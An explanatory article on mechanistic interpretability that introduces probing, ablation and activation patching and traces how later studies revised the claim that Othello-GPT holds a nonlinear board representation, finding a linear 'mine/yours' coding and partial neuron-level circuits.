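# Circuit and world-model claims about language models, re-examined by later researchers

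## What a claim about a model's mechanism says, and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Training sets the numbers in a language model automatically, so nobody designs how the model reaches an answer, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Since about 2021 they have published detailed accounts for particular models and tasks, including how a small model ends a sentence with the right name, how a model trained only on lists of Othello moves represents the board, how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and how they do arithmetic. Other researchers, sometimes joined by one of the original authors, have since re-examined the same models or close copies, and many of the accounts have changed as a result.

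### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model takes text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word or a piece of one. The models at issue are transformers. To show how a transformer works, the example below follows the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" through one, counting each word as one token for simplicity.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on the token and its position. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model behind several of the disputed accounts, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has twelve), and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

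$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream partway through the layer, once the attention heads have made their addition.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It gives each position a weight, which is larger the more closely that position's key matches the query, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream at the current position. For instance, a head at "Tower" could put most of its weight on "Eiffel", so that the vector at "Tower" carries information about one particular tower.

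The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It lengthens the vector, applies a function that suppresses weak entries, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute most of a model's factual recall to these layers. In their example, when the stream carries a strong signal for the Golden Gate Bridge, an MLP layer adds "in San Francisco". For the Eiffel Tower, it would add Paris. A head in a later layer, working at the position of "in", can then put its weight on "Tower" and copy the city to its own position.

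After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "Paris" should get the highest probability. This is only a sketch, because a real model spreads this work over many heads and layers, but the published accounts contain the same kind of explanation.

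Such stories can be tested because the final vector is a sum and the logits are very nearly a linear function of it. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, keeps the function from being exactly linear, but researchers usually treat it as a fixed factor for any one input. They can then split the logit for "Paris" into a share from each head and each MLP layer, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call direct logit attribution in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here perhaps "Paris" minus "Rome". Anything that raises the logits of all city names equally cancels out.

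### Two kinds of claim

A representation claim is the claim that a model's internal vectors encode a variable, such as the city a landmark stands in or the colour of the disc on a square of a board, and that the model uses this encoding to make its predictions. Harding set out three conditions for this in 2023, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises: the activations carry information about the variable, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the variable, meaning they can have the wrong value and so lead to a wrong output. Philosophers disagree about the last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, and also objects that Harding ties each representation to a single task, which makes the resulting claims less general. The condition that the system uses the information has wider support. Beckmann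 and Queloz also want a representation to play a causal part in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are connections from one component's output to another's input. A circuit claim is a claim that a particular subgraph carries out a certain behaviour, and it usually includes a role for each part.

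The standard small example involves an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers from Anthropic, after analyzing toy models with attention heads but no MLP layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, such a model uses two heads to predict C. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream at C also carries the information that B came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the second B computes a query that matches keys containing that information. The best match is at C, so the head attends there and copies C, which raises the logit for C. The claim consists of two nodes, one edge and a function for each node, and each of these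 can be tested.

Larger circuits are harder to identify precisely. Researchers judge them by their faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task), completeness (whether they contain everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether they need all their parts). *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes, explains all three with the best-known example, the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just as John gives something to the other person, so the model should continue with "Mary". Circuits rarely do well on all three criteria. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, so later researchers may well find something that the first account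 missed.

### Probes, and why they are not enough

To find out whether a vector encodes a variable, researchers train a probe on it. They might run the model on a few thousand sentences about landmarks, save the residual stream at the last token of each landmark's name, label each saved vector with the right city, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the vector. Its accuracy on landmarks that it has not seen is the result. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the vector's entries:

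$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the saved vector, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the sums into a prediction. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers in between and can pick up more tangled relationships.

A more powerful probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents a variable, because the probe may be computing the variable from other information in the vector. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2025, in which Sutter and co-workers showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a network with random weights to an algorithm of the researcher's choice. This is why it matters whether a linear probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT, an Othello model.

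Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task the labels are random, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity. In their experiments with ELMo, an older language model, probes for part of speech were about as accurate on a random baseline representation as on the model's second layer. The probes on the baseline were far less selective, which suggests that they were largely recognising individual words and recalling the usual part of speech for each. The similar accuracy therefore does not show that the second layer encodes nothing about grammar.

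Even a simple and selective probe only partly supports a representation claim, because a vector can hold information that no later component reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests with synthetic data in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the task did not need it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to a disconnect between the probe and the model, since the researcher trains the probe separately and its success doesn't show what the rest of the model does with the vectors.

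To show use, a researcher has to change the encoding and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, does this by removal. If $w$ is the direction along which a linear probe reads a two-valued property, the method subtracts from the vector whatever lies along $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and lets the model carry on from $\tilde{h}$. In practice it fits a new probe and repeats the step until linear probes find nothing more. If predictions get worse, that is evidence of use. If they stay the same, the result is harder to read, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

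Researchers can instead push the encoding towards another value. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues tried this with grammatical number, shifting a language model's internal state towards one from which a probe would read the correct number. As Belinkov recounts, this made little difference to the model's predictions in general but improved them on sentences designed to test whether verb and subject agree. That is fairly good evidence that the model uses the encoding and that it sometimes misrepresents number, because correcting the encoding fixed some of its errors. Such edits can also go wrong, by changing their target incompletely or by disturbing other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring both problems.

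### Ablation and patching

Researchers test a circuit claim by intervening on the model's components. Suppose the claim is that one attention head, at the position of "in", retrieves the city. Ablation replaces that head's output with a value that carries no information about the input, and the rest of the computation runs as usual. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" then drops sharply, the head contributed to it.

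*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the options for the replacement value. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary point, and a head that never outputs zeros in normal use may cause general damage downstream when it does. Random noise has the same drawback. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, such as many sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in". Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Both of these methods keep what is constant across the prompts (a place name comes next) and remove what varies (which place), so they come much closer to testing the claim at issue.

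Resample ablation also goes by the name of activation patching, and it works in two directions. A researcher can insert activations from the Colosseum prompt into a run on the Eiffel Tower prompt and see whether the answer breaks. Or the researcher can start from the Colosseum prompt, insert an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, and see how much of the answer "Paris" comes back. Van Duijn and colleagues score the restoring version as

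$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "Paris": in the patched run, in the plain Colosseum run (corrupted) and in the plain Eiffel Tower run (clean). With invented figures, if "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.41 after the patch, the effect is 0.39/0.78, or 0.5. That one activation has closed half the gap.

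Patching a component's whole output changes the input of every downstream component. Path patching replaces the signal along a single connection, so that only one receiving component gets the altered value. A claim about how components are connected needs this kind of evidence, because two heads can each affect an answer without any signal passing between them.

A researcher can test whether an entire circuit is necessary by ablating it and seeing whether the behaviour disappears, or whether it is sufficient by ablating everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices, which can heavily affect a circuit's score.

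### What a second study can find

A second group studying the imaginary head that fetches the city might confirm that the head matters but find that it copies the country, and that a later MLP layer supplies the city. The finding then stands under a new description. If they find that the head fetches the city almost only for famous European landmarks, or in this model but not in an otherwise identical one trained from a different random starting point, the claim narrows. If they find that the original ablation damaged the model in a general way and that other heads fetch the city, another mechanism replaces the published one. The result might also hold up under other prompts and other kinds of ablation. Real accounts have several parts, and later work can confirm some and refute others.

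Narrowing a claim to certain models still requires deciding what counts as the same circuit in a different model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fourth head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests other ways to match components, including by what they do, when in training they appear, how deep in the model they sit and which other components they work with. Trott then measured attention to the immediately preceding token in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. Heads with strong attention of this kind emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion tokens, very consistently across runs and sizes. Their position in the model varied much more. Claims about when such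 heads appear therefore generalize well across these models, and better than claims about where they sit. The study measured only which tokens the heads attend to, which does not establish how they affect the model's predictions.

Trott could do this on a laptop because the Pythia weights are public, including checkpoints from the middle of training. Re-examinations have generally depended on released weights, data and code, but public code does not always run. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reruns interpretability experiments and tried it on 30 projects. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often an ordinary software problem such as a missing package or mismatched array shapes. But AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and a single failed checklist item was enough to count, so the figure is a poor estimate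 of how often published findings fail.

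## How Othello-GPT represents the board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips the trapped discs. A list of moves determines the position on the board, but finding that position requires working through all the flips, because some discs change colour several times in a game.

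In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a transformer trained only to continue sequences also forms an internal representation of whatever produces them. Their model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The training data are sequences of these squares, which don't explicitly record disc colours, flips or which squares are adjacent.

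The team trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Most later work concerns the synthetic version, as do the figures here. On games it had not seen, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

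### The claim of a nonlinear board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh layer. It got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe's extra power alone does not explain its accuracy on the trained one.

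To test whether the model uses this information, the team edited it. They took a position from a game, chose one disc, and changed the residual stream until the nonlinear probe's output showed that disc in the other colour:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector, $p$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board with the one disc changed, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The edit changes the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training a probe. The team repeated the edit at several successive layers up to the last, because information about the original board would otherwise enter later layers. They then ran the model to get its move prediction.

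If the altered board had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the model's nine most probable moves and counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at most about 6 positions in 100 had any errors. The researchers also tested 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, where recalling training games would not help. There, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

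Li and colleagues made two claims that later work has treated very differently. The first is that the model represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The second is that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". They based this on the failure of the linear probes, from which they inferred that any board representation in the model "does not have a simple linear form".

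The second claim mattered beyond Othello because much of mechanistic interpretability assumes that models store each variable along a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can read it with a weighted sum and change it by simple addition. If Othello-GPT stored and used its board in some other form, that assumption would be in doubt.

### Mine and yours

The revision began as a weekend project, which Nanda described in a 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda searched the released model for neurons with a recognisable function. One neuron in layer 5 responded on Black's turns when D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and on White's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move.

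This suggested that the researchers had trained the probes to predict the wrong variable. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once the colours are swapped. A model that codes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, therefore needs only one version of the rule, instead of one for black and one for white.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically on the same model weights. Martin Wattenberg was also an author of the original paper, so the revision was not fully independent. But according to the paper's list of contributions, Neel Nanda discovered the relative coding, Andrew Lee ran all the experiments, and Wattenberg helped with the editing and supplied an analogy. Nanda recounts that the interpretability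 researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing some computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg had expected the representation to be genuinely nonlinear.

The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly. The rows are successive points in the residual stream, from early to late.

| Point | Linear: black, white, empty | Nonlinear: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
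|---|---|---|---|
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Li and colleagues reported that a linear probe for black and white fails. This run reproduced that result, with the probe doing slightly worse than they had reported. But when only the labels are changed, a linear probe beats the nonlinear one at every point in the table.

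### Why a linear probe cannot find the colour

A little algebra shows how the same activations can produce all three columns of figures. Take a square with a disc on it. Let $c$ be the disc's colour, $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Let $t$ be the turn, $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Then

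$$m = c\,t, \qquad\text{and, because } t^2 = 1, \qquad c = m\,t.$$

Now suppose that the model stores $m$ along one direction $u$ of the residual stream and $t$ along another direction $v$:

$$h = m\,u + t\,v + \text{(everything else)}$$

A linear probe for colour takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. If the rest of $h$ contains no more information about the colour, the probe's output is $a\,m + b\,t + k$ for some constants $a$, $b$ and $k$. This output should be positive for a black disc and negative for a white one. There are four cases.

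| To move | Disc | $t$ | $m$ | $c = mt$ | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $a + b + k > 0$ |
| White | black | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-a - b + k > 0$ |
| Black | white | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-a + b + k < 0$ |
| White | white | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $a - b + k < 0$ |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives $2k > 0$, and adding the two for white discs gives $2k < 0$, so no choice of constants can satisfy all four conditions, however much data the probe gets. This function is exclusive or (XOR), the standard example of a function that a weighted sum cannot compute.

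One hidden layer is enough to compute it. With the function $\text{ReLU}(z)$, which returns $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

$$c = \text{ReLU}(m + t) + \text{ReLU}(-m - t) - 1.$$

When $m$ and $t$ agree, one of the two terms equals 2 and the result is $+1$. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is $-1$. Two hidden units per square are therefore enough to compute this, and the probes of Li and colleagues had this type of hidden layer. Nanda speculated that the probes had learned this computation.

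Colour equals $m$ on Black's turns, where $t$ is always $+1$, and $-m$ on White's turns. Linear colour probes trained separately on each player's turns should therefore both succeed and point in opposite directions. Nanda found that each probe was nearly perfect on its own turns and that one was almost the negative of the other. For a probe trained on all turns, the direction reverses with every move, so the two halves of the training data cancel out.

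This also explains the 75% figure. "Empty" means the same in both codings, so a linear probe can still find the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a game. A probe that gets every empty square right and guesses the colour of every disc at random would be right about 75% of the time.

In hindsight, the weak point in the original argument was the control. Testing the nonlinear probe on an untrained network showed that the probe was not replaying the whole game from the list of moves. But the test could not rule out that the probe did some of the computation itself by multiplying the trained model's representation of "mine" by the turn, because an untrained network has no such representation.

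### What changed and what did not

The new coding also made editing simpler. Instead of running gradient descent through a probe, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,w_{\text{mine}}$$

Using the test of Li and colleagues, they measured the average number of errors per position.

| Edit | Average errors |
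|---|---|
| None | 2.723 |
| Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 |

The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 is too small to matter, so plain addition works as well as the original optimisation procedure. This is important because the optimisation could, in principle, have pushed the activations into an unnatural state that happened to produce the right moves, which is why Nanda had been suspicious of it. The systematic evidence comes from the later paper, since the blog post included only a handful of edits, some of which needed adjusting by hand.

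A weighted sum of the model's activations reads the board almost perfectly, so the representation is not nonlinear in any essential way. The claim that the model represents the board and uses it now has stronger support, because much simpler tools can read and edit the representation. Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the original ones. That is fair for the measurements, but it was wrong to infer a nonlinear representation from the failure of linear probes.

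Whether a representation is linear depends on which variable the researcher chooses. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with Wattenberg's analogy, in which a neuron in a model of physics holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity the model needs to compute gravity. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the model does not store the chosen variable along a direction, and the model may still store a closely related variable that way.

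The model could also hold a second copy of the board, perhaps one that records squares as black or white. To look for one, a researcher can delete the first probe's directions and train a new probe on what remains, as in *Amnesic Probing*. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports doing this to Othello-GPT. The first probe, on the residual stream at the end of layer 5, was 99.4% accurate. After the deletion, a new probe was 33% accurate, no better than picking one of the three states at random. That layer therefore seems to hold only one linear copy of the board, although the test cannot exclude a copy that only a nonlinear probe would find.

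Three authors of the earlier papers have since described the geometry in more detail. A linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all of these out of common parts. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, together with a linear map that turns the residual stream into a matrix $B$. Its score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

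$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size by a standard method that does not use the division into squares and states cut its accuracy to 85%, so the reduction in parameters comes from structure that the directions share. The square vectors also preserve some of the board's layout. For a typical square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it. Edits based on the new probe changed the predicted moves as intended. Lee and colleagues show that the 192 directions can be factored this way, but they do not claim that the model itself builds its board out of these parts, and how it uses the directions remains open.

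### Smaller models and other rules

These results all come from one set of weights, and other models might represent the board differently. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), none of whom worked on either of the first two papers, trained their own models with between one and eight layers. In their eight-layer model, linear probes were again more accurate for mine and yours than for black and white. Accuracy for black and white stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer, while accuracy for mine and yours rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

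Even a model with one layer and one head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from a one-layer model. Editing the board representation in a one-layer model did not change its predictions as expected, but a model with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow models encode the board without using it.

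This illustrates why an accurate probe is not enough, but the edits may not have been a fair test of the smallest models. In a one-layer model, the probe reads the residual stream after the only layer. Only the final multiplication that produces the logits comes after that, so the model has no layer left to turn an altered board into a new set of legal moves. Li and colleagues had noticed a similar problem when they edited only the deepest layers of the full model. The same problem probably explains why Hazineh and colleagues found no effect from edits at the last two layers of their eight-layer model, where the probe was as accurate as at any other layer.

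Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits worked best early in the game, and suggested that the model might rely on surface statistics later. But when Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, they got an average of 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without an edit. The methods differ, since Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time and compared whole distributions of logits, while Nanda and colleagues changed every layer and counted wrong moves. Nanda and colleagues' result is fairly strong evidence that the model's representation of the board still affects its predictions late in the game, though it doesn't show that the model relies on that representation alone.

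Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, invented variants of Othello and trained eight-layer transformers, each on one variant or an even mixture of two. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, a move removes the trapped discs from the board, and is legal if it touches a disc of the mover's own colour. Iago keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens that name the squares.

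Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked in every variant. The mixed models apparently did not build a separate board representation for each game, since the directions for one game also worked for the other. Editing a DelFlank board with directions learned from ordinary Othello changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as using DelFlank's own directions.

The scrambled variant, Iago, gave the clearest result. The directions for ordinary Othello and for Iago had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, as unrelated directions would. After the best possible rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated to fit each other. Chawla and colleagues then estimated a single rotation from activations at all layers. They gave the model an ordinary game and applied the rotation to its residual stream partway through the network. The model then predicted the right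 moves under Iago's names for the squares. This worked at every layer except the last. The choice of token for each square therefore affects only the orientation of the board representation in the vector space.

When two games disagreed about the board, the model kept some separate information about each. The directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip differed most on the squares where the two rules were most likely to leave different discs, and by the last layer the chance of a conflict accounted for 95% of the variation in how much they differed. With DelFlank, however, the model mostly represented the ordinary board on long sequences that are legal in both games, which almost never occur in training. At layer 5, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate on these sequences, while one for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate.

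These experiments make it unlikely that the relative coding is an accident of one training run, though Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single architecture. The variants all have rules that treat the two players alike, which is the condition under which "mine" and "yours" should be more convenient than black and white. A game in which the two colours had different powers would be a harder test.

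### Measuring a probe against what the moves give away

The accuracies so far have no natural zero. A probe that is right on 75% of the squares sounds moderately successful, but a good deal of an Othello position is easy to guess from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a limited set of simple facts about the input, without access to the model. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the complete input. Garg calls the difference between them the headroom, and expresses a probe's result as the share of it that the probe recovers:

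$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A value of 1 means the activations yield everything the input contains about the variable, and 0 means they yield no more than the simple facts do. The value is negative if the probe does worse than the simple facts.

Garg, an independent researcher, applied this method to several published probing results, including probes for the locations of place names, but Othello suits it unusually well. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg tried three sets of facts, each including the one before. The move number and the position of the square alone gave an accuracy of 0.62. Adding details of the last few moves raised it to 0.66. The richest set also included whether anyone had played on the square, and if so, who and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would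 look if no disc ever flipped. They gave a floor of about 0.80, and the remaining gap of about 0.20 is due to the flips.

Garg then trained new probes on the released model, using 1,000 games of random legal moves.

| Coding and probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty: linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty: nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty: linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

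The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, which is the accuracy possible from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all flips. The probe's accuracy of roughly 75%, which every group has found, is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the position. Part of the gap arises because the floor uses a nonlinear predictor, so Garg repeated the comparison using only linear predictors. Adding the model's activations to the placement information then did not improve accuracy for black and white, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 for "mine" and "yours".

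The relative coding thus passes a stricter test than the one in the 2023 paper. In the relative coding, placement alone predicts only about 65% of the discs correctly, so an accuracy of 0.99 means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the outcome of nearly all the flips.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe is less reliable because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier studies. Garg describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. Measured from the same floor, the 98.7% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues list for a nonlinear probe would be more than 90% of the headroom. This fits the algebra, since a nonlinear probe with enough data can recover colour from "mine" and whose turn it is.

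The floor depends on which facts the researcher allows. None of Garg's three sets of facts includes an estimate of which discs have been flipped. Adding rough rules for guessing this, such as treating a disc with many later moves around it as likely to have been flipped, would raise the floor and lower the 92%.

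## How Othello-GPT computes the board and chooses legal moves

A probe can find the board in the model's activations without revealing how the model computes or uses it. Nanda's 2023 post suggested that early layers turn the list of moves into a board, and later layers use that board to determine the legal moves. Because the probe reads the board between these two steps, Nanda thought researchers could study each step separately. Editing the board in the activations changes the predicted moves, which supports the second step but does not show that the model uses the board for every prediction.

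### Legal moves before a finished board

Nanda and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT computes the board before it chooses legal moves. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which a linear probe gets all 64 squares right. They also found the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. To see what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, they took the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits and applied it after that layer.

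From about move 30, Othello-GPT sometimes gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is a strict test, because many of them don't affect which moves are legal. But the legal moves still sometimes came first when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each legal move playable.

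The model could plausibly use shortcuts late in the game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder facts about an empty square's surroundings might be enough to predict whether it is legal. But edits to the model's internal board representation still change its predictions after move 30. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggested that several circuits contribute to the answer, or that early layers produce a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. The model does produce a rough prediction early on. After one layer, its top move is illegal in 21.5% of positions, compared with 85.6% for an untrained network, and the rate falls with every further layer.

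The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. The model may stop short of computing the full board because shortcuts are enough to choose legal moves, or it may rely on shortcuts because it can't reliably compute the full board. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### One rule, step by step

In 2024, a team in a training programme run by Nanda tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Othello-GPT computes the board and chooses legal moves, using the original model weights. None of the team members had worked on the original Othello paper.

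*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from the project, describes a simple mechanism for empty squares. Once someone has played on a square, it never becomes empty again, so the model only has to check whether that square appears in the list of moves. Each playable square seems to have one neuron in the first layer that fires when a player has just moved there. One attention head in that layer carries over the square played one move ago, and another carries over the square played two moves ago. The note traces only these two cases in detail and conjectures that other heads handle older moves in the same way. Nanda and colleagues had already found that a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first layer's attention heads.

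Ownership is harder to compute because it depends on the flips. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one example through the first two layers. The team numbers the layers from 0 to 7, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in layer 1, the second layer.

In the example game, the sixth move is A4. After layer 0, the probe gives about equal probability to C4 being "mine" and "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs", the label for discs that the last move captured, since labels are relative to the player who moves next. Most of the change comes from the MLP in layer 1, where neuron L1N421 is one of the largest contributors. When it fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". These squares run in a line from A4 towards the centre.

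The author then found that much of the input that makes L1N421 fire comes from the token for A4 itself and from L0N260, the neuron that detects a move on A4. This suggested a simple rule: if a player has just moved on A4, mark the next three squares in the line as "theirs".

That rule is often wrong, because a move on A4 can be legal by trapping discs along the edge or a diagonal instead. In 13 of 50 test games, the move left B4 or C4 either empty or occupied by the player to move next, and the neuron responded differently in these two situations.

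| When a player moves on A4 | L0N377 | L1N421 | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "theirs" | silent | fires | correct |
| B4 is empty (5 games) | fires | silent | no wrong update |
| C4 is empty (1 game) | silent | silent | no wrong update |
| B4 or C4 is "mine" (7 games) | silent | fires | wrong, corrected later |

L0N377 is responsible for the second row. When it fires, it sends L1N421 a negative signal strong enough to outweigh the signal from the move on A4. Three attention heads in layer 0 control L0N377. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, they carry a large negative signal from that position to L0N377 and stop it from firing, so L1N421 can fire. If B4 does not appear, L0N377 fires and blocks the update. The author did not trace the corresponding mechanism for C4. The rule does not need to check D4, because it is one of the four central squares and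 is never empty.

The full rule therefore pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not whose discs are on them, so it misfires in the last row. In one of those games, the probe classified C4 as "theirs" after layer 1, gave no clear answer after layer 2, and correctly classified it as "mine" after layer 3. In all seven games, the probe classified the squares correctly by the end of layer 4.

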